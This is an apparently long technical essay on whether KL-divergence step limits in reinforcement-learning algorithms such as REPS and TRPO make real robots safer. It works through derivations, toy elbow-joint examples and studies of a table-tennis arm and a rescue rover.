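# Limiting how much a learned control policy changes between updates, and whether this makes robots safer

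## How a learned controller is updated, and why small changes are thought safer

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers traditionally write and tune it by hand. Reinforcement learning replaces part of that work with trial and error. The robot acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into numbers called rewards, and an algorithm changes the controller to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the learned controller a policy. It usually gives a probability distribution over commands for each situation, and the robot draws its command from it.

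Each update puts a controller on the robot that has never run there before. Many algorithms limit how much the policy can change in one update. They do this mainly to make learning reliable, because the data used for an update come from the old policy and are a poor guide to policies that behave very differently. Researchers often also argue that a robot whose behaviour changes in small steps is less likely to do something sudden and destructive. Judging that argument requires knowing exactly what the limit restricts.

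### The loop on one joint

A simple example is a robot arm with a single motor at the elbow. Fifty times a second, a computer reads the joint's angle and speed (the state, s) and sets the motor's torque, or turning force (the action, a). Each of these steps receives a reward, r, which might increase as the joint gets closer to a target angle and decrease slightly with the energy used. After a few hundred steps the trial, or episode, ends and someone returns the arm to its starting position. The algorithm computes a new policy from the recorded states, actions and rewards, and the computer uses that policy in the next episode.

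In *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013), this loop repeats three steps (explore, evaluate and update) until the policy stops changing. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a hundred runs of much the same loop on an arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. The main difference is that the first policy came from a simulator. Episodes lasted 250 or 1,000 steps, with a reset by hand after each.

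The quantity the algorithm tries to raise is the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead, which is two seconds for the elbow, counts for 37% of an immediate one. Kober, Bagnell and Peters point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* that if the discount factor is too low, even the optimal controller can be unstable, so a policy with the best possible return may still shake the machine.

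To improve the return, the algorithm must identify which actions do better than usual. The advantage of an action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. If a torque has an expected return of −8 in a state where the policy averages −10, its advantage is +2, and the update makes it more probable.

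A policy's state distribution is how often it brings the robot into each state. This depends on the robot's actions, so changing the policy changes the distribution, and the algorithm has no data from states that only the new policy reaches.

Most policies for continuous commands are Gaussian. A function μ(s), typically a neural network, gives a mean action, and the robot adds random noise:

a = μ(s) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

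The noise lets the robot explore. A robot that always did the same thing in the same state would never find out whether another action works better. After training, engineers commonly switch the noise off and run μ(s) alone.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

The network behind μ(s) may have many thousands of weights, and limiting how much they change does not necessarily keep an update small. Deisenroth and colleagues explain that a small change in the parameters can produce a large change in the resulting distribution. Distance between parameters also depends on arbitrary choices of notation. Van Hoof's lecture slides, *Advanced Policy Search Methods*, illustrate this with the spread of a Gaussian, which can be written as a standard deviation, a variance or a precision (one over the variance). If the standard deviation of the noise on the elbow doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, it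 changes by 0.1, the variance by 0.03 and the precision by 75, but the arm behaves the same whichever of them the programmer chose to store.

So the usual methods compare what the policies do. (There are exceptions. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does restrict the weights, but only after computing a region of weight space, around a safe starting policy, in which every policy provably meets the safety specification of the original task. The proof does the work there. A bare radius in weight space would come with no such assurance.)

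Two measures of distance between probability distributions p and q come up constantly. Total variation is half the summed difference in probability:

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation between the old and new policies' action distributions in a given state is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the old policy commands more than 10 newton-metres 1% of the time in that state, and the total variation is 0.05, the new policy does so at most 6% of the time.

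The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper bound. It also limits total variation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the inequality D_TV² ≤ D_KL, so a KL divergence of 0.01 means a total variation of at most 0.1. The value of the divergence depends on the order of p and q. With the new policy first, it becomes very large if the new policy takes actions that the old one almost never took, which is why Deisenroth and colleagues prefer that order for robots. The two orders give nearly the same value for very small steps.

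For a Gaussian policy all of this comes down to one short formula. Let the old and new policies have means μ₁ and μ₂ in some state and the same σ. The log-ratio of their densities at action a is [(a − μ₂)² − (a − μ₁)²] / 2σ². Averaged over actions from the old policy, the first square comes to σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)² and the second to σ², which leaves

D_KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ²

If the algorithm caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies at a step limit δ, the mean action can move by at most σ√(2δ), where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's actions. That is 0.14σ at δ = 0.01, the value Schulman and colleagues used in all their simulated locomotion experiments, and 0.32σ at δ = 0.05.

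How far a step limit lets the torque move depends on the σ in that expression. With a limit of 0.01, one update can move the elbow's mean torque by up to 0.14 newton-metres if its exploration noise has a σ of 1 newton-metre, and by up to 0.71 if σ is 5. Training typically starts with a lot of noise and ends with little, so the limit allows the largest physical changes at the start, when the policy is usually at its worst. On an arm with several joints and independent noise on each, the divergences add up, so the joints share one allowance, and a single joint can use all of it.

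### Average and worst-state limits

The divergence so far is for one state, but a policy has a distribution for every state. Two limits are commonly used to combine these divergences into one number. A worst-state limit requires D_KL ≤ δ at every state, while an average limit requires only that the mean divergence over the states the old policy visits is at most δ.

The theory in Schulman and colleagues' paper requires a limit on how much the policy changes in the state where it changes most. They found this impractical because it amounts to a separate constraint for every state, so they limited the average change instead, as a heuristic. They could run both versions only on a simulated cart balancing a pole, where the controller learned somewhat more slowly under the worst-state limit. They concluded that the two limits have a similar effect, but they compared return, not how violently the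 cart moved.

The difference could be large for safety. If an update changes the policy in only 1% of visited states, an average limit of 0.01 allows the divergence in those states to reach 1, and the mean action can move by 1.41σ, ten times the figure above. The average limit doesn't constrain states that the old policy never visits, but the policy's behaviour changes there too, because a neural network shares its weights across all states. States in which a robot is about to fall or hit something should be rare under a good policy, so an average limit constrains changes there the least.

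### The argument for small steps

Deisenroth and colleagues observe that arbitrary exploration can easily damage a robot. They say a robot can explore cautiously if it avoids significant changes in the policy, or if it is explicitly discouraged from entering undesired regions of the state space. They later write that methods that are safe to apply on a real robot "should not allow big jumps in the policy updates", because the resulting behaviour is unpredictable and might damage the robot. Kober and colleagues likewise warn that overly large policy deviations may lead to dangerous decisions on real systems, and van Hoof reminds students that one wild trial could destroy something.

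It is easy to see the appeal. To discourage undesired regions, someone has to say what they are, and has to think of all of them beforehand. A step limit requires no such list; it works the same for a table-tennis arm and a walking robot. The price is that the limit contains no information about harm at all. Whatever protection it gives has to come from the old policy, by way of an argument that goes roughly like this:

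1. The old policy ran on the robot and did nothing intolerable.
2. The new policy is close to the old one.
3. So the robot will move in nearly the same way.
4. So what it does will be tolerable too.

This argument is sensible and probably right for many robots much of the time. But it rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and each step can fail.

The first rests on a limited number of trials. A policy that falls in one of every eight trials on average has a 7% chance of completing twenty trials without a fall.

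The second depends on which measure of closeness the algorithm enforces. A limit on the average change over visited states permits large changes in individual states, as noted above, and in practice the algorithm estimates that average from a finite sample. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a rival method that restricts the robot's actions directly, also criticises trust-region methods with safety constraints (the trust region is the set of policies within the step limit). It argues that their safety bounds hold only for policies close to the current one, and that they give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

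The third step is arguably the weakest, although it looks the most like common sense, because small differences in action can accumulate. Van Hoof suggests thinking of a policy that can go one step left or right in any state. If the old policy picks each direction with probability one half, a worst-state KL limit of 0.01 allows a new policy that goes right 57% of the time. After a thousand steps, the old policy leaves the robot around its starting point, give or take 32 steps. The new one leaves it around 140 steps to the right, even though every decision was within the limit. That is more than four standard deviations from the start, where the old policy practically never went. A feedback loop near the edge of stability can be worse, since a slight change in the controller can turn a wobble that dies out into one that grows.

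As for the fourth step, harm tends to begin at a threshold, so a small change in motion can be enough to cause it. If the elbow used to stop one degree short of the table, extending the motion by two degrees makes it hit the table.

The argument should therefore hold best for short motions through states the robot has visited many times, with a wide margin for error in every direction. Some robot tasks meet these conditions, but others, such as balancing, do not.

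### Noise, bad updates and bad starting points

A bad update is only one reason a learning robot might do something unsafe. Exploration noise can also cause unsafe behavior, and so can a policy that was unsafe from the beginning.

Exploration noise is easy to overlook, but it often changes a robot's commands more than an update does. With new noise at every time step, the difference between two successive commands has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, even if the mean action stays the same. At δ = 0.01, that is ten times the furthest the mean can move in a state where the update stays within the limit. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that random exploration at every time step makes the controls jump and may damage the robot. They recommend holding the exploration fixed for a whole episode or varying it slowly.

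Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the problem on a humanoid's flexible neck, which four tendons pull into position. The policy adjusted the tendon forces thirty times a second, and the software kept each force between 10 and 40 newtons. Despite these limits, the team had to stop the experiment with independent noise early, because the rapidly varying commands were damaging the tendons and would have broken them through friction. Limiting how much the policy changed between updates would not have removed this noise. The team solved the problem by making the noise a function of the robot's state and redrawing that function only occasionally. After two hours of training, the neck reached its targets with average errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees.

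López and Cruz (2026) isolate the effect of noise even more cleanly in *Fade to...Red?*, which compares independent noise with "red" noise, in which each value stays near the one before. Across 6,000 training runs with a simulated arm and hand, red noise cut the jerkiness of the commands to about a third, and the final success rates did not differ significantly. Both kinds of noise have the same normal distribution at any single time step. A KL divergence computed from μ and σ would therefore be zero between two policies that differ only in their type of noise, even though one gives much jerkier commands. Jerkiness was measured only for commands in a simulator, so it is unclear how much red noise would reduce wear on a real arm.

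A step limit addresses the hazard of a bad update, and As and colleagues describe how one bad update leads to the next. Their algorithm keeps a critic, a learned estimate of Q, and moves the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. A critic trained in simulation is wrong about some actions on the real robot. If it overrates one, the update makes that action more common, the robot ends up in states with even less data behind them, and the critic gets worse. They call this a downward spiral. In their analysis, the distortion of a policy update is at most proportional to β × qᴹ × e, where e is the critic's error, β is the size of the policy's learning step, M is the number of corrections to the critic before each policy update, and q is a number below 1. If q were 0.9, making twenty corrections instead of one would reduce qᴹ from 0.9 to about 0.12. So they update the policy less often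 and by less, and also keep data from earlier training. Their method has no KL limit, but it rests on a similar idea, that the policy should not change too much in response to estimates that are still unreliable.

The argument for small changes assumes that the starting policy is safe, but it may not be. As and colleagues consider learning from scratch on a real robot likely to be highly unsafe, so they begin in simulation. A pre-trained policy can be unsafe too. *SLowRL* (2026) deliberately started a legged robot's further training from a fragile one. In such cases, staying close to the old policy keeps the robot unsafe for longer. If the safe torque in some state is 2σ from the current mean, and each update can move the mean in that state by at most 0.14σ, the robot needs at least fifteen updates to get there and runs an unsafe policy in the meantime.

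## Relative entropy policy search on a table-tennis robot and a rescue rover

KL limits came into robotics from research on making learning faster. A policy gradient method estimates how the expected return J changes with each parameter of the policy, then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction of steepest increase. The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, objected that the ordinary rule has inconsistent units. If a parameter is in metres, its gradient is in inverse metres, yet the rule adds the gradient to the parameter.

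Kakade's alternative measures how much the action probabilities change, averaged over the states the policy visits:

Δθ = α F⁻¹ ∇J

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is the step size, and F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of (∇ log π)(∇ log π)ᵀ over visited states and chosen actions. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, so this "natural" gradient gives the most improvement for a given small divergence. If the only parameter is the elbow's mean torque, F is 1/σ² and the approximation becomes the familiar (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ².

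Kakade compared the ordinary and natural gradients on a problem with two states, where staying in the first gave a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second gave 2. The ordinary gradient learns fastest about the states the policy visits most. Because the policy began mostly in the first state, it learned to stay there, and its time in the better state fell from 20% to as little as one step in ten million before it recovered. The natural gradient reached the best policy ten million times sooner. It also did far better than the ordinary gradient in the game Tetris. A greedy method, which switches fully to whichever actions currently look best, improved even faster in Tetris but then got drastically worse, and Kakade had no explanation for this.

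Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, then used the probabilities of whole paths, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces, to derive a measure of distance between policies. This made the natural gradient depend on what the robot does over an entire trial.

Safety became a reason to limit policy changes a few years later. Peters and Schaal (2008), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills with policy gradients*, taught a seven-jointed arm to hit a baseball and required every policy change to be smooth, because drastic changes "can be hazardous for the robot and its environment". Their second reason is easier to verify. Engineers often start a robot's training with human demonstrations, and one large update could erase everything the robot learned from them.

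### What "loss of information" meant

The natural gradient relies on an approximation of the KL divergence that holds only for small steps. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) used the KL divergence itself, also called relative entropy. Their method, REPS, solves for the best policy within a chosen limit on this divergence, which they described as a bound on the loss of information.

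*Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, 2017) explains how a policy update can erase what a robot has learned. The robot keeps recent trials in memory, but older trials survive only through their influence on the current policy. An update that fits the recent trials closely can overwrite what the robot learned from older ones, and the recent trials alone are rarely enough to describe the task.

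One of the test problems in the 2010 paper shows how this goes wrong. Five states form a chain. Moving forward earns nothing until the last state, where each further step earns a reward of 10, but going back to the start earns 2 at any time. A policy that picks either action with equal probability makes four forward moves in a row once in 16 attempts. Suppose an early batch of data contains only rewards of 2, and a large update cuts the probability of moving forward to 10%. The policy now makes four forward moves in a row once in 10,000 attempts, so the robot almost never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. Averaged over 150 learning runs, REPS did better on this problem than either the ordinary or the natural gradient.

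Peters and colleagues worried that learning would settle too early on a poor policy. They didn't argue that limiting policy changes protects hardware. Deisenroth and colleagues applied that argument to REPS in their survey three years later.

### Deriving the update

Let q(s,a) be the fraction of recorded time steps in which the robot was in state s and took action a, and let p(s,a) be the same fraction under the new policy. REPS looks for the p that maximises the average reward

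Σ p(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to three conditions:

- Σ p(s,a) log[p(s,a)/q(s,a)] ≤ δ
- Σ p(s,a) = 1
- for every state s′, Σ p(s,a) P(s′|s,a) = Σ p(s′,a′)

The first condition is the step limit, and the second makes p a probability distribution. In the third, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a takes the robot from s to s′, and the right-hand sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. This third condition requires the robot to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Without it, the optimiser could assign all of the robot's time to high-reward states, even if no policy could keep the robot in them.

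The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each condition a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it, and add everything into one expression called the Lagrangian. With η as the multiplier for the step limit, λ for the total probability and V(s′) for each state's balance, it is

L = Σ p r + η[δ − Σ p log(p/q)] + λ[1 − Σ p] + Σ V(s′)[Σ p P(s′|s,a) − Σ p(s′,a′)]

At the best p, a tiny change in any p(s,a) leaves L the same. Setting that derivative to zero gives

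r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s) − λ − η − η log[p(s,a)/q(s,a)] = 0

Call the first three terms B(s,a). They combine the immediate reward with the change in the robot's prospects, so B does much the same job as the advantage. Solving for p gives

p(s,a) = q(s,a) exp(B(s,a)/η) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. When the data come from the current policy, the new policy's probability for each action is therefore the old probability times exp(B/η), rescaled to sum to one in each state.

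The multiplier η works like a temperature. At a high temperature all the factors are close to 1 and the policy hardly changes, while at a low one the best-scoring actions take over. The engineer chooses δ, and the algorithm finds η and V by minimising what is known as the dual function:

g(η,V) = ηδ + η log Σ q(s,a) exp(B(s,a)/η)

The slope of g with respect to η is δ minus the KL divergence between p and q. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the divergence equals the limit δ. The function is convex, so an ordinary optimiser won't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. In practice, an average over recorded samples replaces the sum over q.

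### Four torques

In the elbow example, suppose we try torques of 2, 3, 4 and 5 newton-metres once each in a single state, and their scores B are −2, −1, 0 and +3, respectively. Each torque makes up a quarter of the data. The table gives each torque's share after one update.

| Step limit δ | Temperature η | 2 N·m | 3 N·m | 4 N·m | 5 N·m | Mean torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the update | – | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.50 |
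| 0.01 | 13.6 | 21% | 23% | 25% | 31% | 3.65 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 14% | 18% | 23% | 45% | 3.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5% | 9% | 15% | 71% | 4.53 |
| none | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |

A tighter limit spreads the weight more evenly across the four trials. At δ = 0.5, one trial determines most of the new policy, which is a problem if its result was due to chance. At δ = 0.01, the other three trials together still have more than two thirds of the weight.

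The exponential weighting can also favour risky actions. According to Deisenroth and colleagues, scoring each candidate by one trial instead of its true average makes the resulting policy risk-seeking, though they add that moderately random systems showed no loss of performance. Suppose one torque always scores 0 and another scores +3 or −3 at random, so that their averages are equal. At a temperature of 1.9, the random torque gets about 2.5 times the weight, because the exponential raises the weight of good trials far more than it lowers the weight of bad ones. At 13.6, it gets only 2% more. Since a tighter limit raises the temperature, this is a reason to use one on a robot that can break itself, and a more specific reason than the general argument for small steps.

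The weights apply only to the sampled torques, so for continuous commands the algorithm then fits a Gaussian to the weighted samples, which introduces sampling error. The average of four random torques typically differs from the policy's true mean by half of σ. A shift of that size is a divergence of 0.125, more than twelve times the tightest limit in the table. Reducing the divergence from sampling error to 0.01 would take about fifty trials per update, even for a single torque.

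### Limiting the states as well as the actions

REPS compares how often the robot is in each state and takes each action there under the old and new policies. The divergence between these two joint distributions equals the divergence between the old and new state distributions plus the average divergence between the old and new policies in the states the new policy visits. REPS limits this sum to at most δ.

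This matters on a robot because damage usually comes from where the robot ends up. If the elbow spends 1% of its time within a centimetre of the table, a relative entropy limit of 0.01 on the joint distribution of states and actions lets the new policy spend at most about 2.7% there. If the old policy never went there, the limit doesn't allow the new one to go there at all. A limit on actions alone doesn't give such a definite bound on where the robot goes.

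In the left-or-right walk described earlier, the new policy changed each decision by a divergence of only 0.01, but over a thousand decisions that adds up to about 10. Nearly all of it appears in the robot's final position, which shifted by 4.4 standard deviations, a divergence of 9.7. A REPS limit of 0.01 would have ruled out the new policy.

That protection is weaker in practice than in theory. The algorithm has to predict the new policy's state distribution from old data. On continuous problems, it also enforces the balance condition only on average, for a set of features that summarise the state, so poorly chosen features can hide a shift in the distribution. Many robot versions of REPS also drop states from the limit. In the episode-based form that Deisenroth and colleagues describe, the algorithm picks one set of controller parameters for a whole trial and limits only how much the distribution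 of those parameters changes.

Abdulsamad, Arenz and colleagues (2017), in *State-Regularized Policy Search for Linearized Dynamical Systems*, studied the effects of limiting only changes to the policy. They considered methods that fit a simple linear model to the robot's last motion and use it to improve the controller. One widely used version limits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over whole paths. The robot's physics are the same before and after an update, so they cancel out of the ratio of path probabilities, leaving only the policy's changes. The limit therefore restricts changes in the states only indirectly, and the researchers warn that successive state distributions can still differ significantly. When this happens, the robot moves into regions where the fitted model is wrong, and learning can oscillate or diverge.

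They added a separate limit on the state distribution at each of the 100 time steps in a trial. In simulation, they compared this method with one that limited only the policy, tuning each separately for every experiment. The task was to swing a two-link or four-link chain upright with weak motors. On the two-link chain with the simpler cost function, both methods reached similar policies, but the state limit needed fewer samples. In the other three experiments it also reached a lower final cost. This is good evidence that states drift enough under a policy-only limit to spoil learning. It is weaker evidence about harm, since they measured only cost. The state limit also requires more computation, because the best policy and the state distribution depend on each other and the algorithm has to alternate between them.

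### Table tennis

The robot experiment in the 2010 paper was simulated. A poster abstract from July 2010, *Reinforcement Learning by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, promised a real robot returning balls, but the paper describes the robot application as still under development.

The simulated arm already had a large set of strokes, such as forehands, backhands and smashes. REPS trained only the gating network, which selects and combines strokes to suit the incoming ball. The reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a failure. When the starting policy succeeded about 24% of the time, learning could settle quickly at a success rate of about 39%. With a better starting policy, the success rate reached up to about 59%. Peters and colleagues don't give the number of trials, the step limit they used, or the success rate of the better starting policy.

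In the first result, the method converged prematurely even with the limit in place, although the limit was supposed to prevent this. Peters and colleagues themselves call REPS sensitive to its starting policy. That makes sense, because REPS multiplies the old policy's action probabilities by weights, so an action the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about safety. It didn't compare different limits or include a version without one. The reward also treated all failures alike, so a swing that would have smashed the arm into the table scored the same as a harmless miss. The ready-made strokes probably did more than the KL limit to keep the arm's motions sensible.

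REPS later ran on real hardware. Van Hoof and colleagues, for example, used it to teach a robot to swing up a pendulum from camera images, with a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly. But the rescue rover shows much more clearly how the limit affects safety.

### The rover's flippers

In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (2016), Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues trained a tracked search-and-rescue robot to drive over a wooden pallet. The robot climbs obstacles by tilting flippers at its front and back. It drove forward at a constant speed for 30 seconds, and its reward was the distance it covered. The controller had six adjustable numbers and set the two flipper angles based on the tilt of the robot's body and the height of the ground about 20 centimetres ahead.

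Their method extends contextual REPS, an episode-based form that can also account for a changing feature of the task, such as an obstacle's height. They kept that feature fixed, so the step limit applied only to the distribution over the six numbers.

They then added a second condition. A physics simulator labelled each trial unsafe if the robot tipped over, hit the ground or an obstacle hard, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor. Averaged over the new distribution, the probability of an unsafe trial had to stay below a threshold, generally 20%. The same derivation goes through with one more multiplier, γ, and each trial's weight becomes proportional to

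exp[(R + γS)/η]

where R is the trial's reward and S is 1 if the trial was safe and 0 if it wasn't. In effect the algorithm pays a bonus for safety, and sets the size of the bonus itself. (Constrained policy optimisation, the subject of a later section, brings a similar limit on expected harm to neural networks.)

The elbow example shows why a KL limit can't do this job. Suppose the highest-scoring torque, 5 newton-metres, also slams the arm into its end stop. Every update in the table then makes the collision more likely, and a tighter limit only slows the increase. Seven updates at δ = 0.01 raise its probability to about 70%, roughly the same as a single update at δ = 0.5. The limit also slows the correction of any unsafe starting policy. Here, one update at δ = 0.01 can't reduce the collision's probability from 25% to below about 19%.

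Something similar happened on the simulated rover when Pecka and colleagues switched off the safety condition in two runs but kept the KL limit. The share of safe trials quickly dropped to almost zero. The robot crossed the pallet faster but hit the ground too hard, and one of these runs earned more reward than any run with the safety condition. The policy had shifted toward rough, high-reward driving through updates that each stayed within the limit.

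The evidence comes from only two runs, and the simulator's designers deliberately made it exaggerate danger by letting it label safe trials unsafe, but never the reverse. No run omitted the KL limit, so the limit may have delayed the decline. I still think the result is strong evidence against relying on a KL limit alone when speed and safety conflict.

The safety condition helped, but most of the time fewer than the targeted 80% of trials were safe. Pecka and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the safe region, which is too irregular for a Gaussian over six numbers to match. Drawing new candidates directly from the weighted samples, without fitting a Gaussian, gave better results. Even meeting the 80% target would allow one unsafe trial in five, which is too many for an expensive robot.

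The team therefore added a third safeguard for the real robot. Before each run, they tested the exact controller that the rover was about to use in the simulator, and drew another if it failed. They then made two updates of ten real runs each. The best simulated policy had earned a mean reward of 0.80. The first ten real runs averaged 0.73 and the second ten 0.85. The KL limit helped modestly by keeping the policy near the region that about 2,000 simulated trials had already explored. But Pecka and colleagues credit the cautious simulator with keeping the learning safe, and the design supports this, because only the simulator could stop a particular controller from reaching the robot. The simulator's results depended on masses and friction coefficients that the team had estimated by hand. When an influential value is unknown, they recommend simulating several possibilities and acting on the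 worst outcome.

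## Trust region policy optimisation: how much a small step guarantees

In REPS the engineer picks the step limit δ, and the derivation doesn't show how small δ must be for the next policy to be better than the last. A line of theory that began in 2002 does show this, and it led to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. However, TRPO takes steps hundreds of times larger than those the theory guarantees will improve the policy.

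### Mixing in a little of a new policy

Greedy updates sharply reduced the performance of Kakade's Tetris player. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows that if the value estimates are off by at most e in any state, one greedy update can lower the return by at most 2γe/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this bound is 198e.

Kakade and Langford proposed a more cautious rule, conservative policy iteration. It mixes a small share α of a target policy, usually the greedy one, into the old policy:

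π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π_old(a|s) + α π_target(a|s)

At each time step the robot follows the target policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. They proved that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1−γ) × [ Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1−α)) ]

Here Ā is the advantage of the target policy's actions, averaged over the states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of that advantage in any state. The gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty roughly as α², so if Ā is positive, a small enough α always improves the return.

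A step small enough to guarantee improvement is very small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that returns lie between 0 and 100. If Ā is 10, Kakade and Langford's rule sets α to 0.00025. The elbow, which acts fifty times a second, would then take one action from the target policy about every 80 seconds, and the guaranteed gain in return would be 0.125.

With a small α, the robot rarely does anything new, but α does not limit how violent a new action can be. If the target policy drives the arm into its end stop at full torque, the mixed policy will occasionally command that torque too.

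The guarantee also depends on where trials start. Kakade and Langford recommend training from a wide mix of starting states, because a robot learns little about states it rarely reaches. The guaranteed improvement is then in the average return over that mix. They say an update cannot, in general, always improve both this average and the return from the usual starting states, so a robot could get worse from the one starting position it uses at work.

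### Where the error comes from

The proof uses an identity that TRPO also relies on. Let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s, and let the new policy control the robot. On average, the advantage of the action it takes at time t, judged by the old policy's values, is

A(sₜ,aₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Multiply each of these by γᵗ and add them up over a whole trial. The V(sₜ₊₁) in each term cancels against the same quantity in the next term. What remains is the discounted reward the new policy earned, minus V(s₀), which is what the old policy would have earned on average from the same start. Averaging over trials gives the performance difference identity:

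J(new) − J(old) = E[ A(s₀,a₀) + γA(s₁,a₁) + γ²A(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The states and actions on the right come from the new policy. The identity is exact for any two policies, however different they are.

An algorithm can't compute the new policy's expected return, J, before the update because it has no data from that policy. Instead, it uses a surrogate objective, L, which evaluates the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visits. L has the same value and gradient as J at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. If the advantages are exact, any error in L comes from differences in how often the two policies visit each state.

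A two-move version of the elbow task shows the error. The arm makes each move either at normal speed, which earns a reward of 0, or fast, which earns 1. Two fast moves in a row slam the arm into the table, and the second earns −20 instead of 1. The policy's only parameter is the probability of a fast move, which starts at 1%. The table below shows what happens when an update raises this probability, ignoring discounting.

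| New chance of a fast move | Gain predicted by the surrogate | Actual gain | Trials that hit the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.04% |
| 6% | 0.079 | 0.027 | 0.36% |
| 11% | 0.158 | −0.052 | 1.21% |
| 21% | 0.316 | −0.524 | 4.41% |

The surrogate uses the correct penalty for a collision, but it is calculated as if the arm followed a fast first move with a second move as rarely as before the update. The resulting error is exactly 21 times the square of the change in probability, which is negligible for the smallest update but larger than the predicted gain for an update of ten percentage points.

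### The theorem and its constant

Kakade and Langford's bound covers only mixtures of policies, which are awkward for neural networks because after a hundred updates the robot would have to store 101 policies and pick among them at random. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any two policies that assign probabilities to actions.

The proof runs the old and new policies side by side with shared random numbers. If α is the total variation distance between them in the state where they differ most, sharing random numbers can make them choose the same action at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. Let ε now be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

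1. In any state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αε in size, because it comes entirely from the actions on which the two policies disagree.
2. The two runs can reach different states only after a disagreement. The chance of at least one disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ.
3. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most 4αε[1 − (1−α)ᵗ].
4. Adding this up over all steps, with later ones discounted, gives at most 4εγα²/(1−γ)².

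As in the collision example, the error takes two departures from the old policy, which is why α appears squared. Since the square of the total variation is at most the KL divergence, the theorem follows:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (worst-state KL divergence), where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

Maximising the right-hand side exactly at every update would never lower the expected return, because the old policy is always a candidate, and for that policy the penalty is zero and L equals J.

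The problem is that C is large: 39,600 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Keeping the penalty below 1 then requires a worst-state KL divergence under about 0.000025, and TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 is about 400 times larger. The next table shows how strongly C depends on the discount factor. It gives the time horizon as 1/(1−γ) steps, at the elbow's fifty steps a second, and the last column applies the Gaussian formula from the first section.

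| γ | Horizon | C, with ε = 1 | KL divergence at which the penalty is 1 | Largest shift in mean torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 seconds | 360 | 0.0028 | 0.075σ |
| 0.99 | 2 seconds | 39,600 | 0.000025 | 0.0071σ |
| 0.999 | 20 seconds | 3,996,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.00071σ |

In the first section's elbow example, the safe torque was 2σ away, and reaching it took at least fifteen updates at a limit of 0.01. With steps of 0.0071σ, it would take 282 updates.

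When ε is 1, a step that uses all of TRPO's usual limit, δ = 0.01, can't raise the surrogate by more than the penalty. A divergence of 0.01 means a total variation of at most 0.1, so by the first step of the proof the surrogate can rise by at most 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 20, while the penalty is 396. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that the new policy is an improvement, however good the data.

Nobody knows ε for a real robot. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) restates the theorem with a constant that depends only on γ and the size of the largest reward. If γ = 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1 in size, the constant is 3.96 million.

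### What the practical algorithm changes

Schulman and colleagues knew that the penalty in their theorem would make learning impractically slow. They also found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably across tasks. TRPO departs from the theorem in the following ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. The algorithm maximises the surrogate over all policies within δ of the old one.
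- It limits the average KL divergence instead of the worst-state one.
- It replaces exact expectations and advantages with estimates from recorded trials. Each recorded action counts in proportion to its new probability divided by its old one. Kakade and Langford's analysis includes the error from estimating advantages, but the TRPO theorem leaves it out.
- It solves even this simplified problem only approximately, using a straight-line approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the divergence.

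The single-path method collects data by running whole trials, which works on real hardware. The "vine" method returns to selected states and tries several actions from each. Its estimates are much less noisy, but it requires putting the robot back into exactly the same state, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

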